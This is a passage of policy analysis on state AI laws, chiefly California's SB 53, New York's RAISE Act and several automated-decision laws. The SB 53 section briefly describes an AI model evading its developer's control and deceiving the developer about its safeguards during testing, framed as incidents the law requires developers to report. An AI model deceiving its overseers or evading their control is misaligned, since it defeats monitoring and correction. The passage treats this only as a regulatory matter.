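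NetChoice, another technology trade group, opposed uniform deadlines for human review and warned that too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good software reduces. Business groups in technology, banking and other industries also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber proposed giving companies at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. Weiser's department kept the January date but offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind the state and that nobody had defined those terms.

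Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to require risk assessments before companies use ADMT. Weiser would have had trouble granting this because the legislature had just removed impact assessments from the law, and a court might well find that he could not restore them by rule. At the October hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

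In late October, the Chamber expected the final rules to come out only shortly before the law took effect. The law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, so a company that rejects an applicant on that date would have to give her an explanation by the end of the month.

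## SB 53, California's narrower frontier law of 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second frontier bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents to the state. It drops the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Much of this approach came from the expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto.

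### The expert group's report

The group, led by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, were among the draft's reviewers. The final version came out on June 17 and took no position on any bill.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) agreed that policy should rest on evidence, but counted simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. The report also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus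 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Most of this evidence came from the developers, who know far more about their models than anyone else. The group compared this with the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while its public statements stressed doubt. Lawsuits eventually exposed this, after decades of avoidable disease. The group did not accuse AI companies of similar conduct. It concluded that the state should require disclosure early and have outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". Disclosure was poor at the time, with 14 major developers averaging 31% for openness about reducing risks in a 2024 index.

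This shifted the debate away from liability, which the fight over SB 1047 had largely been about. The group saw lawsuits mostly as a result of the public having too little information, and it expected companies with open, verified safety practices to face fewer of them. But it did not think disclosure was enough, since a company can publish misleading information.

SB 53 adopted much of the group's advice. Developers must disclose their safety, security and testing practices and report serious incidents, which members of the public may also report. Whistleblowers have some protection even if the danger they report breaks no law. The law left out the group's proposals for more openness about how companies acquire training data and how people use their models, and for legal protection of independent researchers who test models. It also bases some duties on company size, against the group's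 advice.

### How outside audits entered and left the bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37–0. On July 9 he expanded it into a broad transparency bill based on the group's report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, the Assembly privacy committee, still chaired by Bauer-Kahan, added a requirement for third-party audits and approved the bill without a dissenting vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

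The audits would have started in 2030, four years later than SB 1047's. Amendments on September 5, a week before the session ended, removed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a second hearing on September 11, describes these amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied.

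The committee's staff noted that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group had named three key ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. The enacted law's findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

Large developers must still describe how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how much those experts were involved in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside experts could apparently comply by disclosing that.

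The Assembly passed the final bill 45–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

### Which companies and risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The law has no cost test, so it covers Birch, the invented $75 million model that would have escaped SB 1047 because computing had become cheaper. Cedar's maker, which fine-tuned another company's model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, probably has no duties because it did not use enough computing power itself.

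Most of the law's duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. If Birch's developer had revenue of $200 million a year, it would have to report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it would not have to publish a safety plan or risk assessment.

The expert group had cautioned against tests based on company size because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted this passage in opposing the bill. The argument was awkward for them, since opponents of SB 1047 had spent much of 2024 demanding protection for start-ups, but it was fair. The legislature accepted in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

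An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change who was covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year from 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

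- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A $600 million theft by an AI agent would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, but it would fall below SB 53's damage threshold unless it was part of a larger incident. SB 53's definition also omits SB 1047's open-ended category of comparable harms but makes loss of control a separate category.

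### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a *frontier AI framework*, publish it and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and what safeguards it applies. It also describes how the company protects the model's weights from theft, responds to incidents, manages risks from using its models internally and takes account of national and international standards.

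The law does not set a minimum for any of these. For example, a company must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but the law does not specify the threshold. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. For smaller companies, this is little more than a product description, with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can include all this in a *system card*, which many companies already publish with a new model.

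Some of the most serious risks may arise before release, when only the developer is using the model. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Before the September amendments, the bill would have required companies to disclose these assessments publicly, but the summaries are now confidential.

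Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Reporting incidents

Frontier developers of any size have 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

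1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Under SB 53, unlike SB 1047, a developer may never have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is harmed. The expert group had advised the state to start with a narrow list of reportable events, because too many reports can hide the important ones. But the theft of a frontier model is serious, and rare enough that reporting it would hardly have overwhelmed the office.

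The fourth kind is stricter and requires no harm. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls it the first requirement of its kind in the world and gives the example of a developer that has controls to stop a model from helping to build a bioweapon and, during routine testing, catches the model lying about how well they work. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but does not have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it.

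### Whistleblowers and CalCompute

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

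The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside specialist hired to look for flaws in a model. It also does not cover an engineer who works on another product and learns of a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies.

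That criticism is strongest for dangers that are legal. California's general labour law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, now also covers violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team could rely on it if her company broke its published framework, but she would have much less protection if the company followed a reckless one.

The trade associations thought the general law was sufficient and the new terms were too subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. But the general law focused on illegal conduct, and AI company employees had complained about that gap in 2024.

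SB 53 kept CalCompute on much the same terms as SB 1047, with a plan for it now due by January 1, 2027, if the legislature funds the work.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Every covered developer, in enough detail for outsiders to check compliance | Large developers, with no set level of detail | Weakened |
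| Testing | Required before use or release | Large developers publish summaries of their own assessments | Weakened |
| Protection against theft | Required before training | Large developers describe their practices | Weakened |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | None | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | Dropped |
| Transparency report for each new model | None | Required | Added |
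| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | None | Large developers, normally every three months | Added |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors working on these risks | Employees working on these risks | Weakened |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Required | None | Dropped |
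| Plan for CalCompute | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded | Kept |

SB 53 also has lower penalties, and it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. If a developer publishes an honest framework, follows it and still releases a model that helps someone make a weapon, the developer may not have violated SB 53. Victims would have to rely on existing injury law.

### Supporters and opponents

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than fifty supporters of SB 53, including the state's union federation, Common Sense Media, the University of California and several children's advocacy groups. Oakland Privacy, which had supported SB 1047 only if it was amended, supported SB 53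 outright.

The list has nine opponents, compared with well over a hundred for SB 1047 in July 2024. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The other four, including the California Chamber of Commerce, would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, but none of them is on either list. They may have left the matter to their trade associations. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

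Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). It had been more hesitant about SB 1047, and SB 53 met three of the company's requests that the earlier bill had not: 15 days to report incidents, no customer checks at computing clusters and no open-ended category of harm. Anthropic (2025) still preferred a federal law but expected powerful AI to be developed before Washington agreed on one.

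The trade associations thought quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and would attract hackers and foreign spies. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident. The law largely addresses this concern, because the first report needs only a short description and the company can amend it later. The associations also wanted the bill to state that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it, but the final text does not include this directly.

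### Whether the law only codified existing practice

By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, and Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed. On this view, the law required little new of the companies and would mainly add some paperwork.

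Bauer-Kahan gave a short reply in July 2025, when she told the committee that companies would define their own safety protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them". Before SB 53, a developer losing ground to a competitor could quietly skip a promised test. Now that would violate state law, as would a misleading public statement about it. Anthropic similarly argued that, without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

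The reply is convincing for specific promises. If a company commits in its framework to running a particular test before every release, the attorney general can find out whether the company ran it. The reply is much weaker when a company promises "appropriate" safeguards. Making promises enforceable also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make them vaguer, and SB 53 does little to prevent this beyond requiring companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have applied no matter how little a company had promised.

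### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, three months before SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It required a safety plan, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents and banned them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, it did not require outside audits. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

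Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a third law of this kind, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

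### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance plan on December 19, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan set out how the company evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

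It is much harder to know what companies told the state in 2026. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual report on incidents until 2027, and that report will combine the cases and omit the companies' names. The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is also not due until 2027, according to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Until then, the public may have little way to tell whether there were no incidents or several.

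Anyone can compare a company's framework with its transparency reports, but outsiders cannot check whether the company ran its tests properly. The audits would have helped them do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Cuéllar, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Independent checks returned to the legislature's agenda in December 2026. A new bill would place safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Bauer-Kahan also introduced AB 1, with the Speaker of the Assembly as co-author. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1 in *RTFB* (2026), writing that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

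## Later laws on automated decisions in California and three other states

No other state copied Colorado's 2024 act. California, New York and Illinois passed similar laws on frontier AI models, but broad bills on automated decisions either failed or passed only in part. Much of what Colorado attempted now survives in workplace, privacy and civil-rights rules.

### AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025, six months after AB 2930 failed. The April version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), restored most of what AB 2930 had lost in its final weeks. It covered housing, credit, health care and bail as well as jobs, and it applied to government agencies. It also covered redistricting and software that detects student cheating.

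Developers would have had to evaluate each tool before offering it and every year afterwards, recording how accurate they expected it to be and whether it was likely to have a disparate impact. If it was, they would have had to state whether that impact was necessary and whether they had considered an alternative without it. Deployers would have had to submit their tools to outside audits. A person facing a decision could have opted out of the software beforehand, received an explanation within five days and appealed. Colorado's act required no outside audits and had no comparable opt-out of its own.

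SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill, which the Assembly passed 50–16 in June 2025 and two Senate committees approved that summer, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). In September Bauer-Kahan held it over to 2026, which left more time to talk to Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to a CalMatters story carried by LAist. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the technology industry's objections helped stop the bill.

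The bill came back much smaller. Earlier amendments had already removed the opt-out, and in August 2026 Bauer-Kahan removed the impact assessments, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026). The bill now required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information, but no longer required them to test for discrimination. Most of an applicant's rights depended on an *adverse outcome*, such as a rejection or materially worse terms than similar people received, so a tenant whose application succeeded on normal terms would no longer get an explanation.

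The Orange County Business Council described the changes to the bill in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The deadline for some notices had moved from five days to thirty, and the bill no longer covered several uses in education and now included accommodations for hospitals and medical device makers. The council called these "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, mainly because California would add its own duties and liability to other states' rules.

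By then that objection had weakened somewhat. AB 1018 had come to closely resemble Colorado's replacement act, SB 26-189, which has the same 30-day deadline for explaining an adverse outcome, as CFO Dive reported. The two statutes would have differed in their details, but a company hiring in both states could probably have built one procedure for both.

AB 1018 failed in much the same way as the 2024 effort, and on almost the same date. The last version of the bill is dated August 28, 2026, which left only August 31 for a vote under the 72-hour rule. The bill was still awaiting that vote on August 30, but the Senate never held it, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead. Because 2026 was the second year of the session, Bauer-Kahan would have to introduce a new bill to try again. Without a vote, it is hard to tell whether AB 1018 lacked support in the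 Senate or ran out of time.

### SB 7 and SB 947

Bills about current employees did better. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", and the state's union federation sponsored it. The bill would have barred employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline workers. Employers would also have had to tell workers in advance about the automated systems they used, and afterwards if software had been the main basis for such a decision. The Assembly passed it 45–17 and the Senate 28–9 in September 2025, according to *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*, published by McNerney's office. McNerney said hundreds of "bossware" products were on the market and some had caused accidental firings, HR Dive reported.

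Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. He accepted that such tools could harm workers but found the bill too broad, partly redundant and potentially bad for California businesses, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. He objected particularly to requiring employers to send notices about even the most harmless software, and he wanted to see how the privacy agency's new rules worked first.

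McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The case for the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) was partly about discrimination and partly about tools that do not work. One company put cameras in its delivery vans to grade its drivers, but the software marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A hiring tool consistently gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann high scores while she read it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Neither failure necessarily affects one race or sex more than another, so a bill confined to discrimination might miss both.

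The legislature repeatedly narrowed SB 947. It removed workers' right to sue and then, after the committee's June hearing, removed independent contractors from the bill's coverage, which excludes many drivers who work through an app. The June version would have let a worker see a copy of twelve months of data, but the final version requires only a description. The legislature also removed a ban on predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about their jobs.

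CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the resulting text, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use the output. An employee who is disciplined or fired mainly on the basis of software must receive written notice of that, along with a contact and a right to ask what data the software used.

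Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. Under the final law, before an employer could discipline someone mainly over a score like that, a supervisor would have to find support for it. Listening to a few calls might show that the score was wrong. But the law does not say how closely the supervisor must look, and it allows the supervisor to use the same data that produced the score. The June version required an independent investigation.

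WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint is fair for the word "primarily", which the act leaves undefined although most of the duties depend on it. This uncertainty mostly affects employers, because once someone shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules.

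The Assembly passed SB 947 53–14 on August 30, and the Senate passed it 28–10 the next day, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on September 30, his last day to act. No other state bans relying solely on software for these decisions, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Unions had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The politics had changed since the first veto, but SB 947 had also dropped the advance notices that Newsom had objected to most, so he could sign it without contradicting himself.

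SB 947 keeps only human review and an explanation from the Colorado model, and only for discipline and dismissal. It bars employers from using software to break civil-rights law or to infer a worker's race, sex or other protected status, but does not require them to test the software for bias. SB 947 does not cover hiring, so it would not help Maria, the rejected applicant, or the people Schellmann's hiring tool rejected.

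### The Civil Rights Council's employment rules

Two California agencies meanwhile regulated automated decisions under existing statutes. Both finished their rules in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. The Civil Rights Council writes the regulations for the state's employment discrimination law, which covers employers with five or more employees. The council's rules on automated systems took effect on October 1, 2025.

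The regulations make explicit that existing discrimination law applies to automated tools. An employer breaks the law if it uses software that discriminates against a protected group, including through an unjustified disparate impact that nobody intended. This applies even if the software only helps a person decide. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, twice as long as they previously had to keep employment records.

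The rules let a court or the Civil Rights Department consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results, but they do not require testing. If Maria sued a California employer for age discrimination, her lawyer could ask whether it had ever compared the scores of older and younger applicants, and its defence would be weaker if it had not.

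This is close to Google's proposal, during the fight over AB 2930, to clarify the older civil-rights laws. The council kept Colorado's concern with discriminatory results but left out nearly all of the paperwork Colorado required. An applicant may still never learn that software rejected her, a drawback that supporters of AB 2930 raised.

### The privacy agency's rules

The other set of rules provides for notice. In July 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency approved its regulations on automated decisions. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's replacement law takes effect.

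The agency's first formal draft, from November 2024, was much wider. It covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as by producing a score that a recruiter treats as a key factor. It also applied to some targeted advertising, to the monitoring of workers, students and people in public places, and to the use of personal data to train certain AI systems. Business groups objected to the cost, some legislators accused the agency of exceeding its powers, and Newsom wrote to it in April 2025 to urge caution. In May, the agency removed all of these uses from the rules on automated decisions. Its staff expected the change to exempt about 90% of the businesses covered by the draft from that part of the regulations.

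The agency's final rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement and exempt the business, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading the files does not meet these conditions.

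The decision must also be *significant*, meaning it concerns work, housing, education, health care, or financial or lending services. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from its earlier list.

The rules apply only to companies subject to California's consumer privacy act. These are for-profit businesses that have revenue above roughly $26.6 million a year, or that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Government agencies, non-profits and most small employers are exempt. The rules also exclude much of the data held by banks and hospitals, because the act exempts information that federal financial and health privacy laws already protect. As a result, the rules list lending and health care but do not cover many decisions in either field.

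If Maria applied to a large California company in 2027 and its recruiter never opened her file, the rules would probably cover her. The company would have to tell her beforehand that it was using the technology, why, and how it worked. Afterwards she could ask the company to explain the logic behind the decision and how the software's output had affected it. California's privacy act already lets her correct the false gap in her work history.

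A company can refuse to let her opt out if it lets her appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the tool only to judge how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The second exception gives employers some reason to test their software, though the employer first decides whether its tool qualifies.

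Companies must also write a risk assessment before they start using the technology for significant decisions, and have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began earlier. Unlawful discrimination is one of the harms an assessment can consider. Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments in 2026 and AB 1018 lost its own that August, so in California a privacy regulation now comes closer to requiring them than any AI statute does. But the regulation's assessments cover privacy risks generally, and a company could comply without the detailed comparison between groups that an earlier version of AB 1018 would have required.

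### Virginia's veto

Virginia came closest to becoming the second state with a law like Colorado's. Its legislature passed House Bill 2094 in February 2025. The bill's main duties, including reasonable care, impact assessments, notices and appeals, were much the same as Colorado's.

The bill was still narrower than Colorado's act. It covered software only if the software's output was the "principal basis" for a decision, which roughly meant that no person had meaningfully considered the matter. The bill listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Read literally, that definition could have excluded job applicants like Maria.

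Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He argued that its "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would be especially hard on start-ups and small firms without legal departments. He expected Virginia to lose jobs and investment as a result. He also thought existing laws on discrimination, privacy and the use of data already protected the public, and he pointed to his own executive order on AI standards for state government.

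Polis had raised several of the same worries when he signed Colorado's bill ten months earlier. The argument about small firms was fair, since annual assessments cost a small company proportionally more. The argument about existing law was incomplete for the same reason as in California, since those laws did not require companies to check their software for discrimination.

No part of HB 2094 became law. Virginians still have an older right under the state's privacy act to opt out of some automated profiling, but it does not cover employment. Virginia has since adopted an official framework for independent organisations to audit AI systems. WilmerHale lists it as one of three states with such a framework, along with Connecticut and California.

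### Texas and the intent test

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed House Bill 1709 in December 2024, which included most of the duties in Colorado's act. Business and free-market groups attacked it as a Democratic state's regulation brought to Texas. In March 2025, before any vote on the bill, Capriglione filed a replacement, House Bill 149, without those duties. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

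The Texas act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The act also bans social scoring by government and AI designed to encourage suicide or crime. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, as must health care providers who use it in treatment, but private employers and landlords have no such duty.

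The discrimination section of the Texas law covers little, as Amazon's recruiting tool shows. The tool disfavoured women, although nobody seems to have intended it. In Texas, the gap between its results for men and women could serve as evidence, but an official would also need something like an email showing that a manager knew about the bias and kept the tool because of it. Such evidence is rare with software, where bias usually comes from the data.

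Texas thus adopted the focus on intent that Polis had suggested in his signing letter. The act does not cancel older rules, so a rejected applicant in Texas can still bring a disparate impact claim under employment law. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to people who can find and pay for a lawyer. Texas kept the Colorado model's ban on algorithmic discrimination in name, along with some disclosure requirements for public bodies and in medicine.

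### Connecticut's second failure and its 2026 law

Connecticut, where Colorado's text came from, took longest. Maroney brought back his bill in 2025, again as Senate Bill 2, and cut it down to win over critics. The cuts clearly worked in the Senate, which passed the bill 32–4 in May after every Republican senator had voted no a year earlier. But Governor Lamont still thought Connecticut should not regulate ahead of other states, and the House never voted on the bill.

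Connecticut enacted part of the idea that summer by amending its consumer privacy act to require impact assessments for profiling used in important decisions, such as those on credit, housing or insurance. Consumers also gained the right to question the result, learn the reason for it and see the data used. In housing cases, they can correct the data and have the company decide again. The changes took effect on July 1, 2026. Like most state privacy laws, the act does not protect people as employees or job applicants.

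Connecticut's legislature filled some of that gap in 2026 by enacting a broader AI law. Its rules on automated decisions cover employment and mainly require employers to tell applicants and workers when they use automated software to help decide about them. The law omits the general duty of reasonable care that Maroney's 2024 bill would have placed on developers in every field from lending to health care. A separate Connecticut law requires assessments by lenders and landlords, but neither law gives Maria the appeal to a human reviewer that Colorado's 2024 law included.

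## Regulating models compared with regulating decisions

Like Colorado's 2024 act, the later decision laws apply when a company uses software to help make a decision about a person. SB 1047 instead covered models based on their size, regardless of how they were used. The table compares the final versions of the three 2024 bills. The final version of AB 2930, given in the California Legislature's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024), covers only employment.

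| | SB 1047 | SB 24-205 | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, in eight areas | Software that is a substantial factor in a decision about employment |
| Who carries the duty | The model's developer, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
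| Which harm counts | Critical harm | Algorithmic discrimination | Algorithmic discrimination |
| When the duty applies | Before training, before use or release, then yearly | When a developer supplies the system, while a deployer uses it, and at each decision | Before a developer offers the system, then yearly and at each decision |
| Who can detect a breach | Outside auditors, employees and the attorney general | The companies, and the attorney general on request | The companies, and the Civil Rights Department on request |

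The bills differ most in how anyone would find a violation. Under SB 1047, a typical violation would be a missing precaution, such as a test the developer promised in its protocol but never ran. An auditor could discover that from the company's records before anyone was harmed. But if the developer ran every test and the tests missed a danger, the auditor would probably miss it too.

Discrimination usually becomes visible only when the results for many people are compared, and the employer holds those results. Neither decision bill required an outside audit, so officials would have had to request an impact assessment without knowing whether it revealed a problem. The decision bills therefore relied more on companies to examine themselves than SB 1047 did, even though discrimination was already happening and the harms SB 1047 addressed had never occurred.

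### One model, one résumé screener and one employer

Suppose all three bills had taken effect. A company trains Alder, the invented model, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $160 million. A vendor builds a résumé screener on Alder, and an employer with 300 staff uses the screener to reject Maria.

**Alder's developer.** Under SB 1047, the developer would have to test Alder for critical harm, take precautions and report to the attorney general. The tests would have to account for products like the screener, because the California Legislature counted a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative. But they would only have to show whether such products could help cause a catastrophe. The developer would not have to check whether Alder ranks women lower than men, and it would have no specific duty to Maria.

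The developer's position in Colorado would depend on its contracts. The act limited a developer's duty of care to the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system. If the developer licensed Alder to the vendor for hiring software, it would probably have to give the vendor documents about Alder's training data and risks of bias, because the act also required developers to inform other developers. If it sold general access and its terms ruled out hiring, it could argue that it had no such duties. It would very probably have no duties under AB 2930, because it did not design Alder for employment decisions.

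Both bills that regulate decisions would treat the vendor as a developer and require it to give the employer documents about the screening tool. AB 2930 would also require the vendor to share the results of its own impact assessment with the employer.

SB 1047 would almost certainly require nothing of the vendor. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Alder, that is under 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the bill's threshold for fine-tuning was fifteen times that. Supporters promised on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that companies building applications would have "little or no new duties".

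The employer would have to give Maria a notice, an explanation and a chance to correct her data, and in Colorado also an appeal. If a Colorado employer withheld part of the explanation as a trade secret, it would have to tell her so and explain why. SB 1047 would require nothing of the employer.

These duties would leave gaps. Training may have biased Alder toward certain names or universities, and every screener built on it could inherit that bias. The vendor would have to assess its own product, but only Colorado's act might have required Alder's developer to warn the vendor about the model.

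The screener might also work equally badly for everyone. AB 2930 required companies to describe how they had evaluated a tool's validity, but it barred them from using the tool only if they found a risk of discrimination. Or a hacker might manipulate the screener into revealing 50,000 applicants' files. That would not be discrimination, and the damage would be far below $500 million, so none of the three bills would apply, though data security laws might.

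### Whether rules should follow use or size

In his veto message, Newsom contrasted a threshold based on cost and computing power with an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His argument has four steps:

1. The law should put its duties where the risk is.
2. The risk of a system depends on its use.
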